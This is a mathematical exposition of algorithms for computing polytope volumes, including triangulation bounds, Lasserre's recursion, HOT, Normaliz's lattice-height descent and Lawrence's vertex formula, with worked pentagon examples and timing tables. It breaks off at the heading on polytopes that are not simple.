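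A triangulation of the d-dimensional cube that uses only the cube's vertices has at most d! simplices. The vertices of the unit cube have integer coordinates, so the determinant for each simplex is a non-zero integer and the simplex has volume at least 1/d!. The volumes add up to 1, so there are at most d! simplices. Cohen and Hickey's method produces this maximum number on cubes.

Cutting four alternate corners off a 3-cube leaves a regular tetrahedron in the middle, for a total of five simplices, which is the minimum. In a triangulation whose simplices meet along whole faces, every simplex can be reached from any other by crossing shared facets, and each crossing adds at most one new vertex. Such a triangulation with n vertices therefore has at least n−d simplices, which is 8−3 = 5 for the 3-cube.

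In higher dimensions, Hadamard's inequality gives a stronger bound. It states that the absolute value of a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of the matrix's rows. Take the cube with −1 ≤ xj ≤ 1, which has volume 2^d, and any simplex inside it with vertices v0, …, vd. The volume of the simplex is |det M|/d!, where M is the square matrix with rows (1, v0), …, (1, vd). Each row has d+1 entries between −1 and 1, so its length is at most √(d+1). The volume of the simplex is therefore at most

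(d+1)^((d+1)/2) / d!

and any triangulation of the cube needs at least

2^d · d! / (d+1)^((d+1)/2)

simplices. The argument never uses the assumption that the simplex's vertices are vertices of the cube, so adding extra points inside the cube does not get round the bound.

The bound is weak in low dimensions. For the 3-cube it is 3, because the largest tetrahedron fills a third of the cube, but three such tetrahedra cannot fit together to fill it. In dimension 7, the bound first exceeds the one obtained by counting vertices.

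Every triangulation of the cross polytope that uses only its vertices has 2^(d−1) simplices. The 2d vertices form d opposite pairs, and a simplex has d+1 vertices, so it must contain at least one pair. It cannot contain two, because the segments joining opposite vertices cross at the centre, so the four points would lie in a plane. Each simplex therefore contains exactly one pair, which gives it a volume of 2/d!. Dividing the cross polytope's volume, 2^d/d!, by this gives 2^(d−1). Joining each facet to the centre produces twice as many simplices.

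| Dimension | Cube, Cohen and Hickey | Cube, Hadamard's lower bound | Cross polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 158 | 64 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 6,957 | 512 |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 10 million | 16,384 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 33 billion | 524,288 |

At a million simplices per second, Cohen and Hickey's method would need about 77,000 years for the 20-dimensional cube and half a second for the cross polytope of the same dimension. By the Hadamard bound, any triangulation of this cube needs at least 33 billion simplices, which would take about nine hours to process. A triangulation that small may not exist, and the bound provides no method for finding one.

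### Stopping early and ordering the vertices

The recursion described above continues down to single points, even inside a face that is already a simplex. In a simplex, only one facet misses any given vertex, so these steps produce no extra pieces. They still take time, because the program has to find the facets of each face, typically by comparing the face's list of vertices with those of the polytope's facets.

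The 14-dimensional cross polytope is an extreme case. After the first step, all 8,192 remaining faces are simplices. Without a test for simplices, the program continues through 13 more dimensions inside each one, with 16,384 facets to compare against. When Büeler, Enge and Fukuda made the recursion stop at simplices, the running time fell from 7,600 seconds to 65.

The order of the vertices can matter even more. The recursion continues only into the facets that do not contain the chosen vertex, so a vertex on many facets leaves fewer to triangulate. The polytope Fm-6 from the conversion table has 59 facets in dimension 15. A vertex on 15 of them would leave 44 to triangulate, while a vertex on 45 would leave 14. The same choice comes up in every face, so the reductions multiply. In the same study, Fm-6 took 8,400 seconds with one vertex order and 25 seconds with a better one.

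Neither shortcut saves much work on a cube. Its faces are cubes too, and the only cubes that are simplices are points and edges, so stopping at simplices saves only the last step. The order of the vertices makes no difference, because every vertex of a k-dimensional cube lies outside exactly k facets.

Speevak (1986), in *An efficient algorithm for obtaining the volume of a special kind of pyramid*, refined the recursion to stop one dimension earlier, at polygons. The method transforms a pyramid built up from a polygon into a single simplex whose volume is easy to compute. On a cube, the recursion stops at squares instead of cutting each one into two triangles. This halves the number of pieces to d!/2, which is still 1.2 × 10^18 in dimension 20.

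Other simple polytopes have much the same problem. Every face of a simple polytope is simple, so in a face of dimension k with f facets, every vertex does not lie on exactly f−k of them. A good order can still lead the recursion into faces with fewer facets, but there are no highly degenerate vertices to exploit. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Algebraic Volume for Polytope Arise from Ehrhart Theory*, make the stronger claim that all triangulation methods work poorly for simple polytopes.

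Polytopes that are not simple can be just as hard to triangulate if they have few facets and many vertices. The Birkhoff polytope of order n consists of the n × n matrices with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Bruns reports that any of the algorithms in Normaliz is quick for n = 5. For n = 6, the polytope has dimension 25, with 36 facets and 720 vertices, and its lexicographic triangulation is too large to compute. Bruns's rule of thumb is to use the primal algorithm for polytopes with few vertices, however many facets they have.

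The recursion repeats much of its work when it cuts a cube into d! simplices. It reaches many faces by several routes and triangulates them again each time. A 10-dimensional cube has only 59,049 faces, counting the cube itself, but the recursion produces 3,628,800 simplices.

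## Building the volume up from the volumes of faces

A program can avoid this repetition by computing the volume of each face once and reusing it. It needs a formula for the volume of a polytope in terms of the volumes of its facets. *An analytical expression and an algorithm for the volume of a convex polyhedron* (Lasserre, 1983) gives one that uses only the inequalities.

### Lasserre's formula

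Write a_i for row i of A and F_i for the facet where a_i·x = b_i. The formula is

Vol(P) = (1/d) Σ (b_i/‖a_i‖) Vol(F_i),

where ‖a_i‖ is the length of the vector a_i and Vol(F_i) is the (d−1)-dimensional volume of the facet.

To derive it, keep A fixed and treat the volume as a function V(b) of the right-hand sides. Multiplying every b_i by a positive number λ enlarges the whole polytope by the factor λ, so

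V(λb) = λ^d · V(b).

A function with this property is homogeneous of degree d. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and then setting λ = 1 gives Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions:

b_1 · ∂V/∂b_1 + … + b_m · ∂V/∂b_m = d · V(b).

To find the derivatives, suppose b_i grows by a small amount h. The hyperplane of F_i then moves outwards by h/‖a_i‖, and the polytope gains a thin slab of volume about Vol(F_i) · h/‖a_i‖. The derivative is therefore Vol(F_i)/‖a_i‖, and substituting it into Euler's equation and dividing by d gives the formula. *Multivariate Splines and Polytopes* (2008) derives the same result from a recursion for splines, which are functions pieced together from polynomials.

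If the origin lies inside the polytope, b_i/‖a_i‖ is the distance from the origin to the hyperplane of F_i, and each term of the formula is the volume of the pyramid with base F_i and apex at the origin. This is the construction with an interior point from the previous section, except that the facets don't have to be triangulated.

For the pentagon, the facets are edges and d is 2:

| Edge | b_i/‖a_i‖ | Length | Product |
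|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x2 = 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −x1 + x2 = 2 | 2/√2 | 2√2 | 4 |
| x2 = 4 | 4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 3x1 + 2x2 = 15 | 15/√13 | 4√13/3 | 20 |

The products add up to 76/3, and half of that is 38/3.

### Eliminating a variable

In higher dimensions the facet volumes are unknown too, but each facet is a polytope of dimension d−1, so the formula applies to it in turn. To describe the facet with d−1 variables, solve a_i·x = b_i for some variable x_t whose coefficient a_it is not zero, and substitute the result into the other inequalities. The new system describes the projection of F_i along the x_t axis. Projecting multiplies the facet's volume by |a_it|/‖a_i‖, so

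Vol(F_i)/‖a_i‖ = Vol(projection of F_i)/|a_it|.

The square roots disappear, and if the input is rational, so is every number in the recursion.

On the pentagon's right-hand edge, 3x1 + 2x2 = 15, so x1 = 5 − (2/3)x2. Substituting this into the other four inequalities gives x2 ≤ 15/2, x2 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 21/5 and x2 ≤ 4. The projection therefore runs from 0 to 4, and its contribution is (15/3) · 4 = 20, as before.

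Sambridge and Braun (1995) wrote a short C routine that closely follows this recipe. It repeatedly eliminates the variable with the largest coefficient until one variable is left. The volume is then the smallest upper bound minus the largest lower bound, or zero if the difference is negative. The zero rule handles most redundant inequalities. If we add x1 + x2 ≤ 7 to the pentagon, for instance, the "edge" on the line x1 + x2 = 7 would need both x1 ≥ 3 and x1 ≤ 1, so it contributes nothing.

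### Duplicate and parallel inequalities

Duplicate constraints, however, make the result wrong. Suppose we add 2x2 ≤ 8, which is equivalent to x2 ≤ 4. Both copies define the top edge, so the recursion counts its 4/3 twice and gives an area of 40/3 instead of 12. The derivation also fails, because the area has no derivative with respect to the right-hand side of either copy. Lowering one copy's right-hand side shrinks the pentagon, but raising it changes nothing because the other copy still holds.

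The recursion can create duplicate inequalities, so deleting duplicates from the input is not enough. In the four-dimensional cross polytope, every edge lies on four facets. The recursion uses two of them to reach a triangle that contains the edge, and on that triangle the inequalities of the other two become identical. Without a test for duplicates, the recursion doubles the area of every triangle and gives a volume of 4/3 instead of 2/3. If the input has no redundant inequalities, this cannot happen below dimension 4, so a program can pass all its tests in three dimensions and still be wrong in higher ones. Sambridge and Braun's routine does not test for duplicates.

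If an inequality's boundary is parallel to the facet, the substitution eliminates all its variables. On the facet x1 = 1 of a cube, x1 ≥ −1 becomes 0 ≤ 2, which is always true, so the program can drop it. If the input also contained x1 ≤ 2, then on the plane x1 = 2 the inequality x1 ≤ 1 would become 0 ≤ −1. No point satisfies that, so the face is empty and its volume is zero.

A program therefore has to detect zero coefficients and rows that are multiples of each other, which is harder in floating-point arithmetic than with fractions. Sambridge and Braun test in single precision whether the largest coefficient is exactly zero, so a rounding error in the seventh digit can make the program miss a pair of parallel rows.

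### Signs, and where to put the origin

The origin need not lie inside the polytope. If b_i is negative, the origin violates inequality i, and the formula subtracts the volume of the pyramid over F_i instead of adding it.

We can see this on the pentagon by measuring from the point p = (0,4), which violates −x1 + x2 ≤ 2. Moving the origin to p replaces each b_i by b_i − a_i·p, so the right-hand sides become 0, 4, −2, 0 and 7. The bottom edge now contributes 20/2 = 10, the upper left edge −4/2 = −2 and the right-hand edge (28/3)/2 = 14/3. The total is again 38/3. The term −2 is the negative of the area of the upper left corner, which we subtracted from the rectangle at the start.

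Some terms can be negative even when the origin is inside the polytope, because the recursion also uses an origin for each face, and that origin may lie outside the face. On the pentagon's top edge, the remaining variable x1 runs from 2 to 7/3, so the point x1 = 0 is outside the edge and the formula computes the length as 7/3 − 2. Lasserre's method thus mixes triangulation and signed decomposition, and its subtractions cause some of the same numerical problems as the signed methods.

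As with the pyramids in the previous section, it is usually best to put the origin at a vertex, because the facets containing that vertex then contribute nothing. Sambridge and Braun provide a faster routine that skips the branches for these facets, but they warn that it may miss an inconsistent inequality whose boundary passes through the origin.

The same reduction to facets works for integrals. Lasserre (1998), in *Integration on a convex polytope*, extended it to any homogeneous function f. If f has degree q, the integral over the polytope is

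∫_P f = 1/(d+q) · Σ (b_i/‖a_i‖) ∫_{F_i} f.

Every polynomial is a sum of homogeneous polynomials, so this step works for all polynomials. According to Lasserre, repeating it reduces the integral to values of the function and its derivatives at the vertices, and engineers use the method in finite element calculations.

### Storing the volumes of faces

A 10-dimensional cube has 5,120 edges, each the intersection of nine facets. The plain recursion goes through those nine facets in every order, so it computes the length of each edge 9! = 362,880 times.

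To avoid calculating the volume of the same face twice, the program keeps a table of finished faces. It labels each face with the set of inequalities that hold with equality on it, and looks up the label before starting a calculation. Two routes to the same face may eliminate different variables, and the projections then have different volumes. The table must therefore store either the volume of the face itself or the volume of its projection along with the variables the program eliminated.

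Büeler, Enge and Fukuda, whose comparison of methods supplied the conversion times above, tested storage and the choice of origin separately on the 10-dimensional cube. The values in the middle column can be found by counting faces, for a cube initially centred on the origin.

| Version of Lasserre's recursion | Work to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.9 billion visits to edges | 25,000 s |
| Origin shifted to a vertex | 3.6 million visits to edges | 130 s |
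| Storage | 58,025 faces, once each | 21 s |
| Both | 1,023 faces, once each | 0.26 s |

Storage alone made the program about 1,200 times as fast, and the two changes together made it nearly 100,000 times as fast. They work well together because shifting reduces both the number of different faces and the number of visits to them. With the origin at one corner, the recursion reaches only faces that contain the opposite corner. The version with both changes is the "revised Lasserre" method, which Vinci calls rlass.

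### HOT

The same study introduced a method that combines storage with Cohen and Hickey's choice of a vertex in every face. Its name, HOT, stands for hybrid orthonormalization technique. For a face F of dimension k and a chosen vertex v of F,

Vol(F) = (1/k) Σ dist(v, G) · Vol(G),

where the sum runs over the facets G of F that do not contain v. Each term is the volume of a pyramid with apex v. Since v belongs to the face, no term is negative.

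The program uses the "orthonormalization" to compute the distances. Within F, the direction perpendicular to G is generally not that of a_j, the vector that defines G, so the program has to subtract from a_j its components along the normals of the hyperplanes that contain F. If u is what remains, the distance from v to G is (b_j − a_j·v)/‖u‖. The subtraction takes little computation if the program keeps an orthonormal set (mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1) with the same span as those normals.

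Büeler, Enge and Fukuda proved bounds on the running time for the d-dimensional cube. The time grows at least as fast as d! without storage. With storage, it is at most proportional to d^4 · 3^d for revised Lasserre and d^2 · 4^d for HOT.

| Dimension | d! | d^4 · 3^d | d^2 · 4^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 × 10^6 | 5.9 × 10^8 | 1.0 × 10^8 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 4.4 × 10^14 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^21 |

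The bounds leave out constant factors, so they are useful mainly for comparing growth. In dimension 10, both bounds for storage are larger than d!, although storage already helped greatly in the experiment.

The powers come from counting the cube's faces and their vertices. A d-dimensional cube has 3^d faces, counting itself. It has C(d,k) · 2^(d−k) faces of dimension k, each with 2^k vertices, so the vertex lists of all its faces contain 4^d entries. A method that handles faces through their vertices, as HOT does, has to process these longer lists.

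Storage does not help with the cross polytope. All its facets are simplices, so HOT computes their volumes directly and stops after one step, before any face can come up twice. Storage helps when the polytope has many non-simplex faces and HOT reaches each of them by many routes.

### Lattice height

Normaliz uses the same pyramids as HOT but computes with exact integers and fractions, so it cannot use ordinary distances, which can be irrational. For example, the diagonal of the unit square has length √2. The faces of a rational polytope often have irrational volumes too, even when the polytope's own volume is rational. *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice* (Bruns and Ichim, 2018) avoids this problem by measuring distances and volumes relative to the lattice of points with integer coordinates.

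The lattice volume of a k-dimensional face is its volume scaled so that the smallest k-dimensional simplex with integer vertices in a parallel plane has volume 1. For example, the diagonal of the unit square has lattice length 1. For a full-dimensional polytope in ℝ^d, the lattice volume is d! times the ordinary volume.

The lattice height of a point v over a facet works in a similar way. Write the facet's equation as λ(x) = β, where λ has integer coefficients with no common factor. The height is |λ(v) − β|. On a lower-dimensional face, λ may take only every second or third integer value at the integer points, and Normaliz then divides by that step. With both quantities in lattice units, the pyramid formula becomes

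Vol(P) = Σ Ht_F(v) · Vol(F),

and the factor 1/d has disappeared into the scaling.

In the pentagon, v = (0,0) has height 15 over the edge 3x1 + 2x2 = 15. The step from (5,0) to (7/3,4) is 4/3 times the integer vector (−2,3), so the edge has lattice length 4/3 and contributes 15 · 4/3 = 20. The other two edges that don't contain v contribute 2 · 2 = 4 and 4 · 1/3 = 4/3. These three products also appear in Lasserre's formula, but computing them this way doesn't involve √13. Their sum, 76/3, is the lattice volume, and dividing by 2! gives the area, 38/3.

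### Normaliz's descent through the faces

Storing every face until the end of the calculation takes a lot of memory. Normaliz avoids it by going down one dimension at a time and giving each face a weight, which records how much its volume will count in the final answer:

1. Give the polytope itself weight 1.
2. If a face F is a simplex, compute its volume with a determinant, multiply it by the weight of F and add the result to the total.
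3. Otherwise choose a vertex v of F. For each facet G of F that does not contain v, add (weight of F) · Ht_G(v) to the weight of G.
4. After treating all the faces of one dimension, discard them and move on to the next layer.

On the unit cube in three dimensions, with v at the origin, the three squares opposite v each get weight 1. In each square, choose the vertex diagonally opposite (1,1,1). This leaves only the three edges at (1,1,1), each of which receives weight 1 from two squares. Three edges of weight 2 and length 1 give a total of 3 · 2 · 1 = 6, which is 3! times the volume of the cube. A triangulation would list six tetrahedra here, while the descent uses only these three edges.

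In general there is a decomposition into simplices behind the descent, but the program never lists it. The weight of a face combines all the routes that lead to it. Bruns and Ichim compare the number of faces in the descent with the number of simplices that it replaces:

| Polytope | Dimension | Facets | Faces in the descent | Determinants | Simplices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Borda | 23 | 33 | 4.4 million | 901,955 | 2 × 10^10 |
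| 4 rules | 23 | 36 | 652 million | 178 million | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 8x8-score | 55 | 63 | 6.7 million | 343 | 4.2 × 10^40 |
| 20-dimensional cube | 20 | 40 | 1,048,555 | 380 | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 20-dimensional cross polytope | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 524,288 | 524,288 |

The polytopes Strict Borda and 4 rules come from elections with four candidates. Strict Borda describes a voting paradox, and 4 rules describes the election results for which four voting rules pick the same winner. The polytope 8x8-score comes from a problem about ordered score sheets. Its 10^40 simplices are too many for any computer to list, but computing its volume by descent took 4 hours 38 minutes on 20 threads.

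The choice of vertex affects the size of the descent. Normaliz first looks for the vertices with the fewest opposite facets, as Cohen and Hickey's recursion should. It breaks ties by choosing the vertex that lies on the fewest other faces of the same layer. Different faces then tend to lead to the same smaller faces, which typically reduces the total number of faces by 20%.

Most of the remaining design is about memory. Normaliz identifies a face by the facets that contain it, one bit per facet, and recomputes the face's vertices whenever it needs them. Storing the vertices would be somewhat faster, but polytopes with few facets can have millions of vertices. Bruns and Ichim compared the memory needs of three programs, in gigabytes, with Normaliz running on a single thread:

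| Polytope | Revised Lasserre | HOT | Normaliz's descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Borda | 58 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 rules | over 500 | 317 | 35 |
| 20-dimensional cube | 27 | over 500 | 1.1 |

Revised Lasserre and HOT fail on different inputs. HOT ran out of memory on the 20-dimensional cube, which has over a million vertices, while revised Lasserre, which doesn't use the vertices, computed the volume with 27 GB of memory. On the election polytopes, revised Lasserre failed and HOT succeeded. Bruns and Ichim have the impression that the recursion tree of revised Lasserre grows extremely fast. Vinci's version of revised Lasserre also has a preset limit of 254 facets.

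The descent can be slow because, for each face, the program intersects long lists of vertices to find the smaller faces. Unless the polytope is simple, it must then compare the results to see which are facets of that face. The 24-dimensional cube took almost 12 hours on 20 threads. A slanted and stretched copy took 12 hours 40 minutes, even though its numbers were so large that Normaliz had to switch to long integers, so nearly all the time must have gone into the lists of vertices rather than the arithmetic.

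### Merging faces that are copies of each other

All the faces of a cube that have the same dimension are cubes of the same size, so a program needs to compute the volume of only one of them. Bruns added an option to Normaliz that detects such copies. Two faces count as copies if a linear map that preserves the integer lattice carries one to the other, along with the structure needed for the volume. Copies have equal lattice volumes, so the program can keep one and give it their combined weight. To compare faces quickly, it computes a standard form for each one and stores only a short checksum of that form.

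If the polytope is given by its vertices and has many facets, Normaliz also replaces the vertex used in the first step with a point that every symmetry of the polytope fixes, such as the centre of a cube. Facets that a symmetry maps to each other then have the same height and volume, so Normaliz needs to compute these for only one of them. The six facets of the cube with corners (±1,±1,±1) are all related by symmetry, and each has lattice height 1 and lattice volume 2! · 4 = 8. The cube's lattice volume is therefore 6 · 1 · 8 = 48, and dividing by 3! gives its ordinary volume, 8.

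Recognizing copies is expensive, so Normaliz merges faces only if the user asks for it. Bruns's timings, on 32 threads, show gains and losses:

| Polytope | Descent | Descent with merging |
|---|---|---|
| lo-6 | 3 min 17 s | 4.6 s |
| A543 | 37 min | 19 s |
| cr-20 | 8.9 s | 15 s |
| cr-28 | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 21 min |

The polytopes lo-6 and A543 have many symmetries and many faces that are not simplices. On the cross polytopes, the descent has only one step, and grouping the facets took longer than computing the determinants it avoided. The largest ordering polytope whose volume Bruns could compute was lo-7, in dimension 21. The whole computation took almost 22 hours. Finding the polytope's 87,472 inequalities took more than 20 of those hours, and computing the volume took about one.

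For the 24-dimensional cube, merging cut the time from almost 12 hours to five minutes, though the faster run used 32 threads instead of 20. The program still had to work with all the vertices. The 28-dimensional cube has 268 million of them, and computing its volume took 428 GB of memory.

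## Lawrence's formula: one signed term for each vertex

Lawrence's method computes the volume of a simple polytope as a sum with one term for each vertex. Each term depends only on the vertex and the d inequalities that hold with equality there. A program can therefore add the term to a running total and discard the vertex, without enumerating the faces.

### The formula on the pentagon

Take a simple polytope P given by inequalities a_i·x ≤ b_i, exactly d of which hold with equality at each vertex. Choose a function f(x) = c·x + q that is not constant on any edge. At a vertex v, the normals a_1, …, a_d of the d binding inequalities (those that hold with equality) form a basis, so there is exactly one way to write

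c = γ_1 a_1 + … + γ_d a_d.

Let A_v be the matrix whose rows are these normals. Lawrence proved that

Vol(P) = Σ_v f(v)^d / (d! · |det A_v| · γ_1 ⋯ γ_d),

where the sum runs over all vertices. None of the γ_j can be zero. If we leave v along the edge on which every binding inequality except number j stays binding, f changes in proportion to γ_j, so γ_j = 0 would make f constant on that edge.

For the pentagon we can take c = (1,1) and q = 0, so f(x) = x1 + x2. At (5,0), the binding normals are (0,−1) and (3,2), and

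(1,1) = −1/3 · (0,−1) + 1/3 · (3,2).

The determinant has absolute value 3 and f is 5, so the term is 25/(2 · 3 · (−1/9)) = −75/2. The other vertices work the same way:

| Vertex | f(v) | \|det A_v\| | γ_1, γ_2 | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | −1, −1 | 0 |
| (5,0) | 5 | 3 | −1/3, 1/3 | −75/2 |
| (7/3,4) | 19/3 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 361/6 |
| (2,4) | 6 | 1 | −1, 2 | −9 |
| (0,2) | 2 | 1 | −2, 1 | −1 |

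The terms add up to 38/3, the area of the pentagon. The largest is about 60.2, nearly five times that area. Lawrence's formula commonly produces terms much larger than the volume, and in floating-point arithmetic their cancellation can make the computed volume badly wrong, as the section on rounding explains.

A program that finds the vertices with the simplex method gets these numbers with little extra computation. The method keeps an array of coefficients, the tableau, and updates it at every step. The bottom row of the tableau contains f(v) and the γ_j, and |det A_v| is the product of the pivots, the entries that the method has divided by so far. Lawrence visits the pentagon's vertices in the order of the table. The four pivots are 3, 1, 1/3 and 1, which give determinants of 3, 3, 1 and 1.

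### Gram's relation

The proof starts from an older identity about cones. The tangent cone of a face F is the set of points that satisfy every inequality binding on all of F. For a vertex of the pentagon this is a wedge, and for an edge it is a half-plane. No inequality is binding on the whole pentagon, so its tangent cone is the whole plane.

Gram's relation is a signed sum of all these cones, with a plus sign for faces of even dimension and a minus sign for faces of odd dimension. In this sum, every point of the polytope counts once and every other point counts zero times.

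Hüttemann (2018), in *On a theorem of Brion*, gives a short proof by counting faces. A point of the polytope lies in every tangent cone, so the signed sum covers it

(number of vertices) − (number of edges) + (number of 2-dimensional faces) − …

times, where the last face in the count is the polytope itself. This number is the Euler characteristic, and it equals 1 for every polytope. For the pentagon it is 5 − 5 + 1.

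A point outside the polytope violates at least one inequality. A face is visible from the point if it lies on a facet whose inequality the point violates. The point lies in the tangent cone of a face exactly when that face is not visible. The visible faces form a single patch of the boundary without holes. Such a patch has Euler characteristic 1, as does the whole polytope, so the remaining faces contribute 1 − 1 = 0. From (0,4), for example, we can see only the pentagon's upper left edge and its two endpoints, which count 2 − 1 = 1. The other faces are three vertices, four edges and the pentagon itself, which count 3 − 4 + 1 = 0.

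According to Haase's *Polar decomposition and Brion's theorem*, Brianchon proved the three-dimensional case in 1837 and Gram found it independently in 1874. Sommerville published a proof for all dimensions in 1927, which Grünbaum corrected in the 1960s.

### Sorting the faces by their highest vertex

Gram's relation has a term for every face, while Lawrence's formula has terms only for vertices. Since the function f is not constant on any edge, each face has exactly one vertex where f is largest, and we can group the terms of Gram's relation by that vertex.

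On the pentagon, f is largest at (5,0) for two faces, the vertex itself and the bottom edge. The vertex's tangent cone is the set where x2 ≥ 0 and 3x1 + 2x2 ≤ 15, and the edge's tangent cone is the half-plane x2 ≥ 0. Adding the vertex's cone and subtracting the edge's leaves the region where x2 ≥ 0 and 3x1 + 2x2 > 15, with a minus sign.

The same cancellation happens at every vertex v of a simple polytope and leaves a single cone there, which Lawrence calls the forward cone. It consists of the points that violate each binding inequality j with positive γ_j and satisfy each one with negative γ_j. Its sign is (−1)^e, where e is the number of positive γ_j.

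To prove this, describe each face that contains v by the set S of inequalities that are binding on the whole face. The face has dimension d − |S|. Let W be the set of inequalities at v with negative γ_j. Leaving inequality j behind makes f decrease if γ_j is positive and increase if it is negative, so f is largest at v exactly for the faces with W ⊆ S. For a given point x, let T be the set of inequalities at v that x satisfies. Then x lies in the tangent cone of the face exactly when S ⊆ T. The group of terms therefore covers x

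Σ (−1)^(d−|S|) times, over all S with W ⊆ S ⊆ T.

If T contains W and some further inequality, the sets S fall into pairs that differ only in whether they include that inequality, and their terms cancel. If T does not contain W, there are no sets S to sum over. The sum is therefore nonzero only for the points with T = W, which form the forward cone, and there it equals (−1)^(d−|W|) = (−1)^e.

The forward cone opens in the direction in which f grows. If r_j(x) = b_j − a_j·x is the slack in inequality j, then

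f(x) = f(v) − γ_1 r_1(x) − … − γ_d r_d(x).

In the forward cone, each r_j is either zero or opposite in sign to γ_j, so f is at least f(v). *Exact Euler Maclaurin formulas for simple lattice polytopes* also constructs the cone from the edges at v, by reversing every edge along which f decreases. Varchenko found the decomposition independently of Lawrence.

Haase compares the formula to sweeping a plane across the polytope, with changes occurring only at the vertices. On the pentagon, the line x1 + x2 = s moves outwards from (0,0) as s increases. Until s = 2, the part of the line inside the pentagon is the same as the part inside the quadrant x1, x2 ≥ 0, which is the forward cone of (0,0). After that, the quadrant includes too much at the upper left, and the negative cone at (0,2) removes the excess. The cones at (5,0) and (2,4) make similar corrections. Beyond the last vertex, (7/3,4), the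 line no longer meets the pentagon, and the positive cone there adds back what the other cones have subtracted twice.

### Cutting the cones to a finite size

The forward cones have infinite volume, so we cut them off with a half-space f(x) ≤ t, where t is at least the maximum of f on P. This half-space contains P, so the signed volumes of the cut cones still add up to the volume of P.

Each cut cone is a simplex, apart from some of its boundary. Use y_j = |r_j(x)| as coordinates. The cone becomes the region where every y_j ≥ 0, and the cut becomes

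|γ_1| y_1 + … + |γ_d| y_d ≤ t − f(v).

This is a corner simplex with legs of length (t − f(v))/|γ_j|, so its volume is the product of the legs divided by d!. Returning to the original coordinates divides the volume by |det A_v|. For the pentagon, f is at most 19/3, and cutting there gives:

| Vertex | Forward cone | Signed area of the cut cone |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 361/18 |
| (5,0) | x2 ≥ 0, 3x1 + 2x2 > 15 | −8/3 |
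| (7/3,4) | x2 > 4, 3x1 + 2x2 > 15 | 0 |
| (2,4) | −x1 + x2 ≤ 2, x2 > 4 | −1/36 |
| (0,2) | x1 ≥ 0, −x1 + x2 > 2 | −169/36 |

The total is again 38/3. Here the decomposition is just one large triangle with three smaller ones cut off.

To get Lawrence's formula, combine the sign of each cone with the absolute values in its volume. The signed volume is then

(f(v) − t)^d / (d! · |det A_v| · γ_1 ⋯ γ_d),

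a polynomial in t. The sum over all vertices is also a polynomial in t, and it equals Vol(P) for every sufficiently large t. A polynomial that is constant for all large t is constant everywhere, so we can set t = 0, even though the half-space f(x) ≤ 0 may not contain P at all.

Kim (2015), in *Volume of Hypercubes Clipped by Hyperplanes and Combinatorial Identities*, describes each term at t = 0 as the signed volume of a simplex with one vertex at v and the opposite facet on the plane f(x) = 0. For v = (7/3,4), this simplex is the triangle bounded by the lines x2 = 4, 3x1 + 2x2 = 15 and x1 + x2 = 0, with its other corners at (−4,4) and (15,−15). Its area is 361/6, and most of it lies outside the pentagon.

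Stopping at a smaller t is useful too. If we sum the cut cones only over the vertices with f(v) < t, we get the volume of the part of P where f(x) ≤ t. For the unit cube and a vector c with positive entries, this gives

1/(d! · c_1 ⋯ c_d) · Σ (−1)^(number of ones in v) · (t − c·v)^d,

where the sum runs over the cube's vertices with c·v < t. The part of the unit square where x1 + x2 ≤ 3/2, for example, has area ½(9/4 − 1/4 − 1/4) = 7/8. The sum can have up to 2^d terms, so it does not conflict with the #P-hardness of cutting a cube with one inequality. Kim extends the formula to cubes cut by several inequalities, but notes that it loses its advantage over Lawrence's general formula as their number grows.

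### Finding a valid f

Almost every choice of c works, but an algorithm needs one that is certain to. Lawrence suggests

c = (1, M, M², …, M^(d−1))

for a sufficiently large number M. Along an edge with direction u, the rate of change of f is u_1 + u_2 M + … + u_d M^(d−1). This is a non-zero polynomial in M, so it has at most d−1 roots, and every M beyond the largest root of any edge is valid. On the pentagon, the edges give the values 1, 3M − 2, M + 1 and M, so any M other than 0, 2/3 and −1 is valid, and M = 1 gives the c used above. When A and b are rational, Lawrence notes that the number of digits M needs is at most polynomial in the size of the input. A valid c can still be a bad one numerically, if f is nearly constant on some edge.

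The choice c = (1, …, 1) is always valid for polytropes, which are polytopes whose inequalities all have the form x_i ≤ β, −x_i ≤ β or x_i − x_j ≤ β. The name comes from tropical geometry, which replaces addition with taking the minimum and multiplication with addition. Polytropes are convex in both the tropical and the ordinary sense.

In *Computing the Volume of Polytropes*, Hong-Minh and Sheehan (2024) use this structure to simplify Lawrence's formula. The matrix of normals is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1, so |det A_v| is always 1 and drops out. Along an edge, some coordinates change by equal amounts and the others stay fixed. The sum of all the coordinates therefore changes along every edge, so c = (1, …, 1) works. The γ_j are then non-zero integers between −d and d.

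One of their examples is the hexagon where 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2 and |x1 − x2| ≤ 1:

| Vertices | f(v) | γ_1 · γ_2 | Term for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1 | −2 | −1/4 |
| (2,1) and (1,2) | 3 | −2 | −9/4 |
| (2,2) | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The area is 8 − 9/2 − 1/2 = 3. Almost all polytropes are simple, so the formula usually applies directly. A d-dimensional polytrope also has at most C(2d,d) vertices, which is 184,756 in dimension 10. It can have 110 facets there, and for a general polytope with that many, McMullen's bound allows about 101 million vertices. Hong-Minh and Sheehan put the total work at C(2d,d) · d³, which grows like d^2.5 · 4^d. (They simplify it to d² · 4^d, but lose a square root from Stirling's formula on the way.)

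### Polytopes that are not simple

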